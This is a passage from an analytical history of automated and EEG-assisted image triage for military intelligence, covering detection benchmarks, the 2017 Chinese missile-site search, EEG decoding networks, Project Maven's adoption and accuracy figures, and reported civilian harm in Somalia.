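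Scores also depended heavily on where the training images came from. Xia and colleagues trained a detector to find planes and small vehicles in an older aerial collection. It scored 89% on other images from that collection but 54% on DOTA. A military user might see a similar drop when moving a detector to a new region or satellite.

### Where those scores stood by 2026

Detection scores on the original DOTA images rose from 54% in 2017 to about 81% by October 2026, with the detector that Hu, He and colleagues (2026) presented in *RiO-DETRv2*. *Strip R-CNN* (2025) and *MKSNet* (2025) reported slightly higher scores, 82.3% for a single model and 84.3% respectively. For these scores, a predicted box fits well enough if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. When Hu and colleagues also averaged over stricter requirements, their best score was 54.1%.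 The looser standard is more relevant for triage because an analyst only needs to know where to look.

Very small objects remained difficult. *FGAA-FPN* (2026) describes a later version of DOTA that adds labels for objects of 10 pixels or less, more than doubling the number of labeled objects in the same images to 403,318. The best score on that version in *Strip R-CNN*'s comparison was 72.3%. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on another collection, whose objects average about 10.6 pixels. The best detector reached 59.2% by the loose standard, and none exceeded 21% by the strict one. *LEVIRDet* (2026), which covers 159 categories, reports strict scores of 16% to 18% for small objects and 67% to 69% for large ones.

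Progress on xView is harder to judge. Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained 11 detectors on it, and the best scored 19.7%, below the 25.9% reached in 2018. The two studies divided the images differently for training and testing, so the lower score does not show that detectors got worse. But it suggests that a good general-purpose detector could still struggle with xView's 60 unevenly represented categories.

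### The search for Chinese missile sites

Curt Davis of the University of Missouri told SpaceNews that most earlier studies he had seen were experiments on limited data. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) directly measured how much work a detector would save an intelligence agency, which benchmark scores do not measure. They compared people searching by eye with people checking places that a network had picked out.

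A missile site of this kind usually has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post. Marcum and colleagues used images in which each pixel covered one metre and kept only sites less than about 250 metres across, so that a site fitted inside one chip. Such a site is far easier to see than a truck, which would be only a few pixels wide at that resolution.

They chose an area on the coast opposite Taiwan that contained 14 known sites, and left those sites out of the training. They trained on the other 94 Chinese sites in their collection, which came from a list published on a blog. For contrast, they added 376 chips of ground five kilometres from those sites. They started with ResNet-101, a version of the 2015 contest winner with 100 layers of filters, pretrained on ImageNet. To get more training data from the 94 examples, they shifted, mirrored and rotated each chip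 and made black-and-white copies, which produced 9,504 versions of each.

On Chinese sites withheld from training, the network had a balanced accuracy of 98.2%. A network trained on 2,209 sites worldwide reached 96.4%, and Marcum and colleagues suggest that a detector built for one region may work better than a general one. But they tested each network on its own collection of sites, and the Chinese sites look more alike, so the Chinese test may have been easier.

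The search covered 88,640 square kilometres, roughly the area of Portugal. The network scored 19.7 million overlapping chips, each 256 metres across, and flagged 9,278 with at least 99% confidence. Because the chips overlapped so much, the network would normally flag a real site in several neighbouring chips. A second program therefore grouped neighbouring flags, dropped isolated ones and ranked the rest. This left 2,079 candidate places covering about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the land.

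Those candidates included 15 of the 16 sites known by the end of the study, and the other 2,064 candidates were false. The network had also flagged the sixteenth site, with 99.999% confidence, but the grouping program discarded it because no neighbouring chip passed the threshold. Although the network had a balanced accuracy of 98.2% and flagged fewer than one chip in 2,000, over 99% of its candidates were wrong because there was only one site for every 5,500 square kilometres.

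People then picked out the real sites. A web page showed them one candidate at a time, and they pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it.

| | By eye, some experience | With the network, novices | With the network, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sites found by each, out of 16 | 15, 12, 14 | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 15, 15 |
| False positives from each | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
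| Average time | 57.2 hours | 42.3 minutes | 43.0 minutes |

The novices were therefore 81 times as fast as the people who searched by eye. The two groups were about equally accurate. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed sites and false positives, averaged 89.9% for the novices and 90.0% for the manual searchers. For the speed comparison, Marcum and colleagues subtracted 2.7 hours from the 59.9-hour manual search to account for land that the network skipped because the images were too coarse.

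Different people did the two searches, but this probably doesn't explain the saving. The manual searchers averaged about 700 hours of experience with such imagery, while the novices had none, and the manual searchers' supervisor rated them above their peers. The evidence for equal accuracy is weaker, because one group had only three people and the other four, and one novice found just 11 sites. One of the two experts was Davis, who had prepared the briefing materials.

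The count of 16 sites also depends partly on the searches. All three manual searchers found two sites that were not on the original list, and five of the six people using the network also found both. A site that everyone missed would not appear in the results. Several independent searches make such a miss less likely but cannot rule it out.

The factor of 81 covers human labour but not computer time. Preparing the training data and training the network took about 23 hours, and scanning the area took about 13 more on four graphics processors. Before scanning, the images also took up to eight hours to prepare, apparently for each of the ten blocks into which the team had divided the area. On 2017 equipment, a single search might have been no faster than a search by eye. The advantage would grow with repeated searches, because the trained network can scan new images without retraining.

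In a follow-up, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), the group trained more networks to find the parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles, and combined their results. The networks learned to recognise each part from examples. Sajda's group had also described objects as arrangements of parts, but with rules written by hand.

### How far the result can be compared with EEG triage

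Marcum and colleagues cite an EEG study by Bigdely-Shamlo and colleagues, in which people looked for planes in pictures of London, as evidence that showing chips one after another speeds up review. They adopted the serial display but had reviewers press keys instead of wearing an EEG cap.

Their study and the missile-site study by Mathan and colleagues had the same kind of target, chips of similar size, and manual search as a baseline. The reported gains over manual search were a factor of 81 with the network and nearly six with EEG and button presses. These factors are not directly comparable, because Mathan's military analysts covered 0.15 square kilometres a second by hand, while Marcum's students covered about 0.43.

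A better comparison is the area covered per second of human time. EEG triage covered 0.86 square kilometres, apparently counting only viewing time, and the network covered about 35, counting the review of every candidate. The network's advantage is roughly fortyfold. Differences in imagery, terrain and people could change that figure considerably, but they are unlikely to give EEG triage the advantage, because it requires a person to view every chip. At ten chips a second, each covering 0.09 square kilometres, showing the Chinese search area once would take about 27 hours without breaks.

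The hit rates are much weaker evidence of which method is better. Mathan's analysts found 96% of sites with triage, while Marcum's novices found 86% and the experts 94%, the most that the candidate list allowed. But Mathan's analysts worked on much smaller images, and a site counted as found if a highlighted area overlapped it, whereas Marcum's reviewers had to decide that a particular place was a missile site. Neither study tested both methods on the same images, so they don't show which would miss fewer sites.

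EEG could in principle have helped with the last step. The novices spent about 1.2 seconds on each candidate, and a stream of ten a second would have shown all 2,079 in three and a half minutes. That would have saved at most about 39 minutes in a search that took 57 hours by eye, and calibration and a check of the flagged candidates would have used up part of the saving. The candidates would also have been hard for a decoder to classify, because they were places that the network had confused with missile sites, and the decoder in the experiment by Marathe and colleagues had done badly with lookalikes.

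The comparison also depends on the choice of target. Marcum and colleagues could build their detector because someone had already listed missile sites across China. They would have had no such list for a new kind of installation.

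## 2014 to 2018: deep networks read the EEG, and the first comparisons on the same images

Convolutional networks could improve the EEG decoder as well as automatic detection, because sorting a second of brain activity into "target" or "non-target" is also a classification problem. From 2014, researchers also compared a vision program, an EEG decoder and a combination of the two on the same search tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had done something similar in 2008, but their viewers were not looking for the categories that the programs had to identify.

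### Filters across the scalp and along time

An image network slides small square filters across and down the image, because neighbouring pixels are usually related. An EEG recording is also a grid, with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment, but the order of the rows is arbitrary, so neighbouring rows may come from opposite sides of the head. The skull and scalp also spread each brain signal over many electrodes, so a filter that covered only a few rows would miss much of it. Networks for EEG therefore use separate filters for electrodes and for time.

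Cecotti, Eckstein and Giesbrecht (2014), in *Single-Trial Classification of Event-Related Potentials in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Tasks*, built a network whose first filters cover all 32 electrodes at once and slide only along time. The output of filter m at time t is

c_m(t) = f(b_m + Σ_i w_mi · x_i(t))

where x_i(t) is the voltage at electrode i, w_mi is its weight, b_m is a constant and f keeps the result between −1 and 1. Sajda's decoder also weighted the electrodes, but with different weights for each tenth of a second. In this network the same weights apply throughout, and a later layer learns which moments matter. Four such filters reduced 832 numbers (32 electrodes at 26 moments) to 104. The whole network had about 4,400 weights, compared with 33,402 for a version without the filters.

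*EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2016) introduced the US Army Research Laboratory's network, which also has filters along time. The first version filtered across electrodes before filtering along time, and a 2018 revision reversed the order. In the revision, each time filter spans half a second and learns to pick out a slow wave or a faster rhythm. The network then learns separate electrode weights for each time filter, because different rhythms are strongest over different parts of the head. Another set of filters summarises the results over half a second, and the last layer turns the summaries into probabilities.

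For recordings from 64 electrodes, the smallest version has 256 weights in its time filters, 512 in its electrode filters and 1,066 in total. Two rival networks had 104,002 and 174,127. A small network helps because there are few target responses to learn from. In the P300 test by Lawhern and colleagues, each person saw about 2,000 pictures, roughly 300 of them containing a target, and only half of the recordings were used for training. A network with far more weights than examples can overfit, which means it memorises the noise in those examples and then does badly on new ones.

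### Modest gains over older decoders

Cecotti and colleagues compared their network with 11 other decoders in three experiments. In the first, eight people looked for faces among cars in deliberately noisy pictures, shown at two a second, and the network had the highest AUC, 0.861. In the other two, ten people looked for a person in scenes from a combat video game. A linear classifier had the highest AUC in both, 0.869 at ten pictures a second and 0.854 at five. The classifier used xDAWN, which weights the electrodes to make target responses stand out from the rest of the recording.

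The face experiment also provides evidence on whether EEG can reveal targets that viewers miss. When Cecotti and colleagues included only the pictures that viewers had responded to correctly, the network's AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.932. They suggest that missed targets may have produced a smaller P300 or none at all. If so, the decoder tends to miss the same targets as the viewer.

Lawhern and colleagues found a clearer advantage for networks. In their P300 test, 15 people looked for vehicles and people in natural scenes shown at two pictures a second. EEGNet and both larger networks did significantly better than a method that had won an earlier EEG decoding contest, whether or not they had trained on the viewer's data. The three networks did not differ significantly. The older method beat all the networks on a different brain response, which follows a computer's mistake, when decoding people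 whose data had not been used in training.

The viewers in the P300 test also pressed a button for each target, so part of what EEGNet detected may have been the hand movement. In one trained network, one of the four electrode filters picked up activity over the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. Removing that filter lowered the AUC only from 0.905 to 0.887, so the network did not depend heavily on it.

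Another network from the same laboratory had a smaller lead. According to SPIE's *A novel convolutional neural network for deep-learning classification*, a single network trained on 18 people had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the next best method. Its designers said they could not yet make a meaningful statistical comparison. But the single network would have been useful even with equal accuracy, because the other method needed a separate model for each person.

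The best AUC ranged from 0.72 to about 0.9 across these experiments, while the leading decoders within each experiment differed by much less. The viewers, the search task and the display speed therefore probably mattered more than the choice between a good linear decoder and a deep one.

### The NAILS benchmark

The NAILS contest of 2017 (Neurally Augmented Image Labelling Strategies) gave teams the same recordings to decode. Ten people had each done six search tasks, viewing six images a second, with targets in 5% of the images. The images came from standard collections of scenes, objects and aerial views of vehicles.

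*Deep Learning Approaches for P300 Classification in Image Triage*, by Solon, Gordon and colleagues, describes the winning entry, an extended EEGNet with a balanced accuracy of 88.4%. This result is weak evidence that deep networks were better decoders. Trained on a third of each viewer's labelled recordings, the network scored 84.6%, while an older method based on xDAWN scored 85.3% with the same amount of data. The network reached 88.4% when trained on four fifths of the recordings. The researchers did not enter the older method with the larger share, so the extra data could explain the whole improvement.

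Networks trained across viewers scored lower, at 77.2%, and adding other people's recordings to a viewer's own did not reliably help. Even with individual training, the winning network's balanced accuracy on Solon and colleagues' validation data ranged from 82.9% to 96.5% across viewers.

Its average on those data was 92.1%, almost four points higher than on the contest's test data. Solon and colleagues suggest that overlapping recordings may have contributed to the difference. Each recording covered one second of EEG after an image appeared, but the next image followed a sixth of a second later, so neighbouring recordings shared up to 0.83 seconds of EEG. They split the recordings at random, so nearly the same stretch of EEG could end up in both the training data and the data used to check the decoder. They also warned that contests using stored recordings do not test whether a decoder works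 live.

Differences between viewers also come from experience. In *Exploring EEG for Object Detection and Retrieval* (2015), Mohedano, Salvador and colleagues had eight people search video stills for small objects, such as a police logo. The three who already knew the images had significantly higher AUCs than the five who did not. Those three were also involved in the project, so they may have tried harder. An intelligence analyst would know the type of image but would not have seen the particular pictures.

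One way to get more training examples is to reuse old recordings. The network in *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks* was trained on recordings from earlier experiments and then decoded responses from a different one. Individual differences remain a problem, however. In 2026, *Overcoming subject variability in P300 decoding based on quantification by deep learning* still described conventional decoders as inaccurate on new people and dependent on tedious calibration.

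### Satellite chips scored by pictures and by EEG

Manor, Mishali and Geva (2016), in *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface*, compared a neural network for images with one for EEG on a search of satellite imagery. Two students trained in aerial image analysis looked for buildings across 100 square kilometres. The imagery had half-metre pixels, and Manor and colleagues cut it into 9,411 chips, each 200 metres across and overlapping its neighbours by half. About 10% of the images were targets, which contained structures such as buildings or roads, and the rest showed only natural ground. Each student did six sessions of about 9,000 showings, two at five chips a second and four at ten.

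The EEG network followed a design from Manor and Geva (2015), *Convolutional Neural Network for Multi-Category Rapid Serial Visual Presentation BCI*, that included a safeguard against overfitting. It filtered the signal across 64 electrodes and then along time. The picture network was very small for 2016, with a single layer of filters, and it reduced each chip to 40 numbers. The students saw the chips at full resolution, but Manor and colleagues shrank them to 50 by 50 pixels for the network, so each pixel covered four metres of ground and a small house was only a few pixels wide.

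A third network joined the other two before the final decision, and both parts were trained together. The table gives averages over the 12 sessions. The scores for EEG alone and pictures alone are approximate because they were calculated from the differences that Manor and colleagues report.

| | Hit rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EEG alone | about 67% | about 76% |
| Pictures alone | about 71% | about 81% |
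| EEG and pictures | 78% | 85% |
| EEG and pictures, with picture features learned only from non-targets | 74% | 81% |

The picture network beat the EEG network in 11 of the 12 sessions, even though its pictures were blurred. Combining the two raised the hit rate by 7 percentage points over pictures alone and 11 over EEG alone. The combination's false-alarm rate, 8.2%, was not significantly different from the picture network's. In this experiment, EEG helped the machine find more targets, whereas DARPA had mainly wanted it to remove the machine's false alarms.

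The benefit depended on how the two sources were combined. When each network made its own decision and another classifier merged the decisions, balanced accuracy was 82%, only about a point above pictures alone. The better combination's gains over pictures alone were statistically significant for hit rate and balanced accuracy, but not for AUC after correction for the number of tests. All 12 sessions came from the same two people, so they are weak evidence of how other viewers would do.

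### Training without target examples

The last row of the table comes from a version meant for searches where nobody knows beforehand what the targets look like. Manor and colleagues trained its picture part as an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the picture from them. They used only non-target chips, so the network learned to describe empty ground, and its description of a building might look unusual. They then joined these descriptions to the EEG network.

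This version had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the combination whose image component was trained on targets. It found about 7 percentage points more of the targets than EEG alone. Manor and colleagues took this as evidence that a machine could add useful information about unfamiliar targets.

The experiment does not fully test that claim. Although the autoencoder learned only from non-targets, the final network trained on labelled targets and non-targets. It could therefore learn which picture descriptions went with buildings, and the test targets were buildings and roads too. To test the method on unknown targets, the experimenters would have had to train the whole system on one kind of target and test it on another.

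### Near-copies in the test

The way Manor and colleagues divided their data may have made all the scores too high. For each session, they put a random 80% of the showings into training and the rest into the test. But a session could show the same chip up to four times. If a chip appeared twice and one showing was in the test, there was about an 80% chance that the other was in the training data. If it appeared four times, there was over a 99% chance that at least one of the other three showings was.

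The overlap between chips made this worse. Away from the edges, every chip shared half its ground with each of four neighbours, so part of a building's surroundings could appear in both the training and test chips. Some of the picture network's success may therefore have come from memorizing particular places. Testing on a separate area, as Marcum and colleagues did, would have prevented this.

The random split could also have helped the EEG network. Each recording lasted 0.9 seconds, so at ten chips a second it overlapped the recordings for the next eight chips. Solon and colleagues suspected the same problem in their own checks. Only a new test could show whether the split favoured the pictures or the EEG.

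Manor and colleagues said that the images might have been "too easy" for the picture network and proposed harder targets for the next experiment. The images were not trivial, since a simple linear classifier found only 58% of the targets, with a false-alarm rate of 34%, though telling buildings from natural ground is easier than telling a missile site from other structures. However, the picture network was small and was given blurred images, and a larger one pretrained on photographs might have done much better. The experiment shows that even a simple vision network could compete with EEG, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the gap in performance between them.

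### Mines in sonar images

*Automated Detection of Mine-Like Objects in Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (Barngrover, 2014) tested EEG alongside an older kind of vision program in a search for sea mines. It used 450 sonar images with 150 views of 17 dummy mines. A US Navy research centre helped to collect the images in San Diego Bay, according to UC San Diego's *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface*.

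The vision program compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, which suits sonar images because a mine appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow. It had been trained on 975 other images. Barngrover could make it stricter by requiring more overlapping detections before it flagged a place.

| Setting of the vision program | Mines found | False positives per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
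| Permissive | 98% | 146 |
| Stricter | 96% | 28 |
| Strictest | 90% | 11 |

In the test of EEG alone, six people viewed pieces of the sonar images, each a sixteenth of an image, at five a second. They did much worse than the vision program, though Barngrover plotted the results as curves and gave no single score. The mine could be anywhere in a piece, so the viewers had a fifth of a second to find a small object. The result reflects how hard the small objects were to find in that time, as well as the weakness of the EEG signal.

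Barngrover then showed viewers wearing EEG caps small image chips centred on the places the program had flagged. The benefit depended heavily on the viewer. At the permissive setting, none of the 13 viewers improved on the program's overall accuracy, although one removed about 50 false positives per square kilometre while still finding most of the mines. At the strictest setting, two of five viewers did substantially better than the program.

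It is unclear whether those two viewers needed the EEG cap. At the strictest setting, the program flagged only 415 chips, and 134 of them contained a mine. Targets were too common to produce a good P300, so Barngrover added 2,985 chips known to be empty. Showing all 3,400 took about 11 minutes without breaks. In that time, someone could have looked directly at each of the 415 flagged chips for 1.6 seconds, but Barngrover did not test this.

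Barngrover, Althoff and colleagues (2016), in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, added a final classifier that used the program's image measurements and EEG scores from five or six people. It did better than both the program alone and the best single viewer. But it needed several people to watch the same chips, and it was also trained on 225 sonar images that the original program had not used. They did not compare it with a classifier trained on the same images without EEG, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training rather than from the viewers.

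### Vision, EEG and a button

The Army Research Laboratory's work on combining people and machines compared the same search with and without EEG when button presses were also available. DARPA's published results lacked this comparison. Liu, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *Fuzzy Decision-Making Fuser (FDMF) for Integrating Human-Machine Autonomous (HMA) Systems*, analysed recordings from 17 people watching indoor and outdoor photographs at five a second. The participants looked for one kind of object at a time, such as chairs, doors or stairs, and pressed a button when they saw it. Each person viewed 18,000 photographs in an hour.

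The vision program searched 25 boxes in each photograph for objects, and the highest box score became the photograph's score. This gave Liu and colleagues one score per photograph from each source, so they could compare the AUCs directly. They combined the sources with a method that accounts for each one's uncertainty.

| Evidence used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Button presses alone | 0.640 |
| Best EEG decoder alone | 0.711 |
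| Vision program alone | 0.828 |
| Three EEG decoders and button presses | 0.769 |
| Vision program and three EEG decoders | 0.859 |
| Vision program and button presses | 0.890 |
| Vision program, button presses and best EEG decoder | 0.896 |

The vision program alone did better than EEG and button presses together. Adding button presses, which don't require an EEG cap, raised the vision program's AUC by 0.062, and adding the best EEG decoder as well raised it by only another 0.006. Using all three EEG decoders instead of only the best one slightly lowered the AUC, to 0.887. Liu and colleagues do not report a significance test for the 0.006 gain.

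On their own, button presses were worse than the best EEG decoder, but they were more useful in combination with the vision program. The experiment does not establish why. Perhaps presses gave little information about most pictures but were strong evidence of a target in a few that the vision program had scored too low. EEG might add more at ten pictures a second, when the timing of presses is less informative.

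For Liu and colleagues, the method of combining the evidence affected the result more than including EEG did. Their own method reached an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.860 for a weighted average. Better computing could therefore improve the result without better measurement of the brain.

None of the three comparisons used a vision network as capable as those winning the ImageNet contest. Manor's network was very small, Barngrover's program compared rectangular regions of the image, and Liu's used SIFT features, as Kapoor's had in 2008. Each vision program still did better than EEG alone.

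Solon and colleagues acknowledged a growing belief that deep learning had made EEG triage irrelevant. They replied that vision networks matched people only where large labelled collections existed, and that it was still unclear how to use such networks when labels were few or the images needed expert knowledge. They gave satellite and medical images as examples. The missile-site search by Marcum and colleagues, published the same year, weakens this argument for satellite images because its network learned from only 94 known sites, but it does not address targets with no known examples.

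## 2017 to 2026: automatic detection in military service

The US armed forces adopted automatic detection. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, grew into a targeting system with tens of thousands of users. DARPA's EEG programme for image analysts ended with three prototypes, and no agency appears to have announced that it put one into regular use.

### What became of the EEG programmes

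DARPA wanted a working tool from the start, and its 2005 call for proposals (SAM Daily, 2005) invited bidders to plan a second phase leading to a prototype for analysts' offices. About six years later, the programme was nearing the end of its third and final phase, according to Seffers in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*. Teledyne, Honeywell and a team from Columbia University and the company Neuromatters had each built a prototype. Analysts tried all three at a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) test facility and also searched in the usual way for comparison.

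NGA was then to decide "which prototypes, if any" it would field. Todd Hughes, by then DARPA's programme manager, expected the method to let analysts search an area at least twice as fast. That was modest, since 12 defence analysts had improved by at least 600% in the second phase, according to programme documents.

The Kurzweil Library's *From bench to bunker* (July 2012) still described the system as under development. Neither DARPA nor NGA appears to have published the results of the final test or a decision on fielding. An intelligence agency could use such a tool without saying so, but NGA's later interest in neuroscience had a different purpose. NGA says its GEOCOG programme looks for unobtrusive ways to measure analysts' behaviour and mental state, to find out whether new software helps them. HRL Laboratories, which had developed the vision algorithms for CT2WS, won NGA backing for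 a system that uses analysts' neurophysiological signals to assess AI tools. Neither project uses brain signals to find targets.

The Army also kept funding brain research. Its research laboratory began a ten-year alliance with companies and universities in 2010. Army Research Laboratory (2021) describes the alliance as a programme of basic science and technology transition.

Deep learning probably did not end DARPA's programme. The final tests took place before a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest in late 2012, and Maven started five years after that. If NGA turned the prototypes down soon after the tests, automatic detection was still poor at the time. NGA's reasons are not public, but calibration, electrode gel and large differences between viewers could all have contributed to that decision.

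### From drone video to a targeting system

Maven's founders faced the same shortage of analysts that had led DARPA to EEG. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Cameron Stanley, who led Maven before becoming the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people watching screens "get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted". Maven was meant to let software direct their attention, whereas EEG triage would have sped up the viewing but still required someone to watch the footage.

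Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven in 2017 and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The first models went into use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) gives these dates, citing *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

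The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then adapted a video-analysis tool to choose targets in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces Bloomberg's description of an early exercise in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers studying the same kind of images at their computers agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

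For *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco interviewed people involved in the exercises and watched one in June 2023. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles, each ending with an exercise in which soldiers tried the latest version. By the time of Probasco's study, a cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

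The name Maven now refers to a set of vision models that find and label objects in drone and satellite imagery. It also refers to the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software, which displays those detections on a map with many other kinds of data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. A user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, and order the strike from the same screen.

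Maven gained official standing as its use grew. According to a Palantir press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), Maven moved to NGA in 2023 and became a "program of record" there, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Smart System by the end of September and moved its oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) also reports that the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the system rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

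The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

### What adoption shows

Adoption on this scale is good evidence that commanders find the Smart System useful, but much weaker evidence that its vision models are accurate, because much of the benefit comes from its other functions. Cukor said that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that collected the data in one place would be worth buying even if its vision models were mediocre. According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), by September 2026 the Pentagon was also using the system for logistics, readiness and budgeting, which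 do not depend on recognising objects in images.

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 has a similar limitation, because it sets an exercise with practice targets against a real war and counts only staff. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficiently soldiers could process targets. A cell could become more efficient while choosing the wrong object more often, and nobody could tell from the staff numbers. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

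Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. EEG triage with button presses would still take about 14 years at the nearly sixfold speed-up that Mathan and colleagues reported. Even with a much better decoder, every EEG stream would need a rested person in a cap, whereas a vision model can run on as many computers as its owner will pay for. The military therefore had a strong reason to prefer automatic detection, even where it was less accurate than a person.

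### The published accuracy figures

Few accuracy figures from military use are public. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats one from Manson's book, for the first Maven models. The best-known comparison, of Maven with soldiers, comes from Bloomberg's 2024 article on the project. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes it to Pentagon data. The last row of the table comes from an Air Force general's account of a separate, experimental program, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

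| Who or what identified the objects | Conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Under 30%, at times under 10% |
| Maven, reported in 2024 | Various kinds of imagery | About 60% |
| Maven, reported in 2024 | Snow and other bad conditions | Under 30% |
| Soldiers and analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps | Various kinds of imagery | 84% |
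| Experimental Air Force program, 2021 | New sensor and viewing angle | About 25% |

The 60% and 84% are the shares of objects identified correctly. Reports of the comparison give no false-alarm rate, so Maven's 60% might reflect a strict threshold as well as a weak model. How rare the tanks were also matters, as Marcum's search of China showed.

The 84% figure comes from soldiers looking at images deliberately, not from decoding their EEG while pictures flashed by at ten a second. The 24-point gap therefore supports having a person check what Maven finds. It does not suggest that an EEG decoder would have beaten Maven, because a decoder recovers less than a careful viewer sees.

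Maven's 60% figure is probably out of date. CSIS writes that the Smart System's performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2023–2024 exercises, but it gives no accuracy figure. NGA, which produced Maven's vision models for several years, describes how much work its models do. According to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, they now automate large portions of imagery analysis but are worse than analysts at interpreting context. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a further fivefold increase, but these figures don't measure how often the faster system is wrong.

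Such a figure would be most useful beside one for the older method. In a report on testing AI for the Air Force, the National Academies expect users to judge any AI system against how well they did the job before they had it. For Maven, that would mean giving analysts the same images with and without its detections and counting missed and false targets. Marcum and colleagues ran a test much like this in 2017, but the military has not published one for Maven.

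### Why detectors fail when conditions change

The Air Force case is the clearest public example of a detector failing because its images changed. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, said the program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and on that data it was right about 25% of the time.

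The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its answers on the data that it mostly got wrong. People sometimes mistake it for the program's earlier accuracy and describe a fall from 90% to 25%. Simpson said the program had performed well in the original conditions but gave no accuracy figure for them.

The drop occurred because a missile on its launcher looks very different from the side than from above. From the side it has a long, distinctive outline, but from above it may be little more than a thin rectangle. A network trained on side views has learned filters for edges and shapes that are missing from overhead views. Rotating and mirroring the training pictures, as Marcum's group did, would not have helped, because neither produces a view from above. The developers needed pictures from the new angle, and military archives often hold plenty of one kind of image and almost none of another.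 According to Defense One, pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers therefore increasingly train on artificial images generated from real ones.

The false confidence comes from the way a network turns scores into probabilities. In the formula given earlier, only the differences between the scores matter. With two categories, a gap of 2.2 gives the higher one a probability of

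1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) ≈ 0.90

Training widens the gap on pictures like those in the training set. The formula doesn't measure whether a new picture resembles them, so an unfamiliar picture can also produce a wide gap and a confident wrong answer. A rule that sent only low-confidence detections to a person could therefore have missed most of this program's errors. Simpson blamed the training data for the failure and did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic detection.

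Weather and place have similar effects. Snow covers the edges of vehicles and changes their contrast with the ground, which could account for much of Maven's drop to under 30%. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, so the drop would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for soldiers looking at the same images. The first Maven models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. The Wire China, in an interview with Manson, describes the system's later move from deserts to the South China Sea, where the backgrounds and many of the targets are different.

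Developers can correct some of this. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that its developers quickly improved it once told of the problem. Such fixes depend on someone noticing the errors. The organisers of an exercise can identify missed targets because they know where the targets are, but in a war a missed tank may go unnoticed until it fires.

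An opponent can also change the conditions on purpose. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) reported that the Pentagon was worried that someone could trick its detectors into reporting false targets or missing real ones. A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that automatic targeting works on fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Camouflage and decoys also deceive people, and an EEG decoder would not help if the viewer did not notice the target.

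### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026 by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compared reported civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived at a base used by US special forces. Bot Mutiny gives the counts for the two years before and the two years after December 2017. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
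|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

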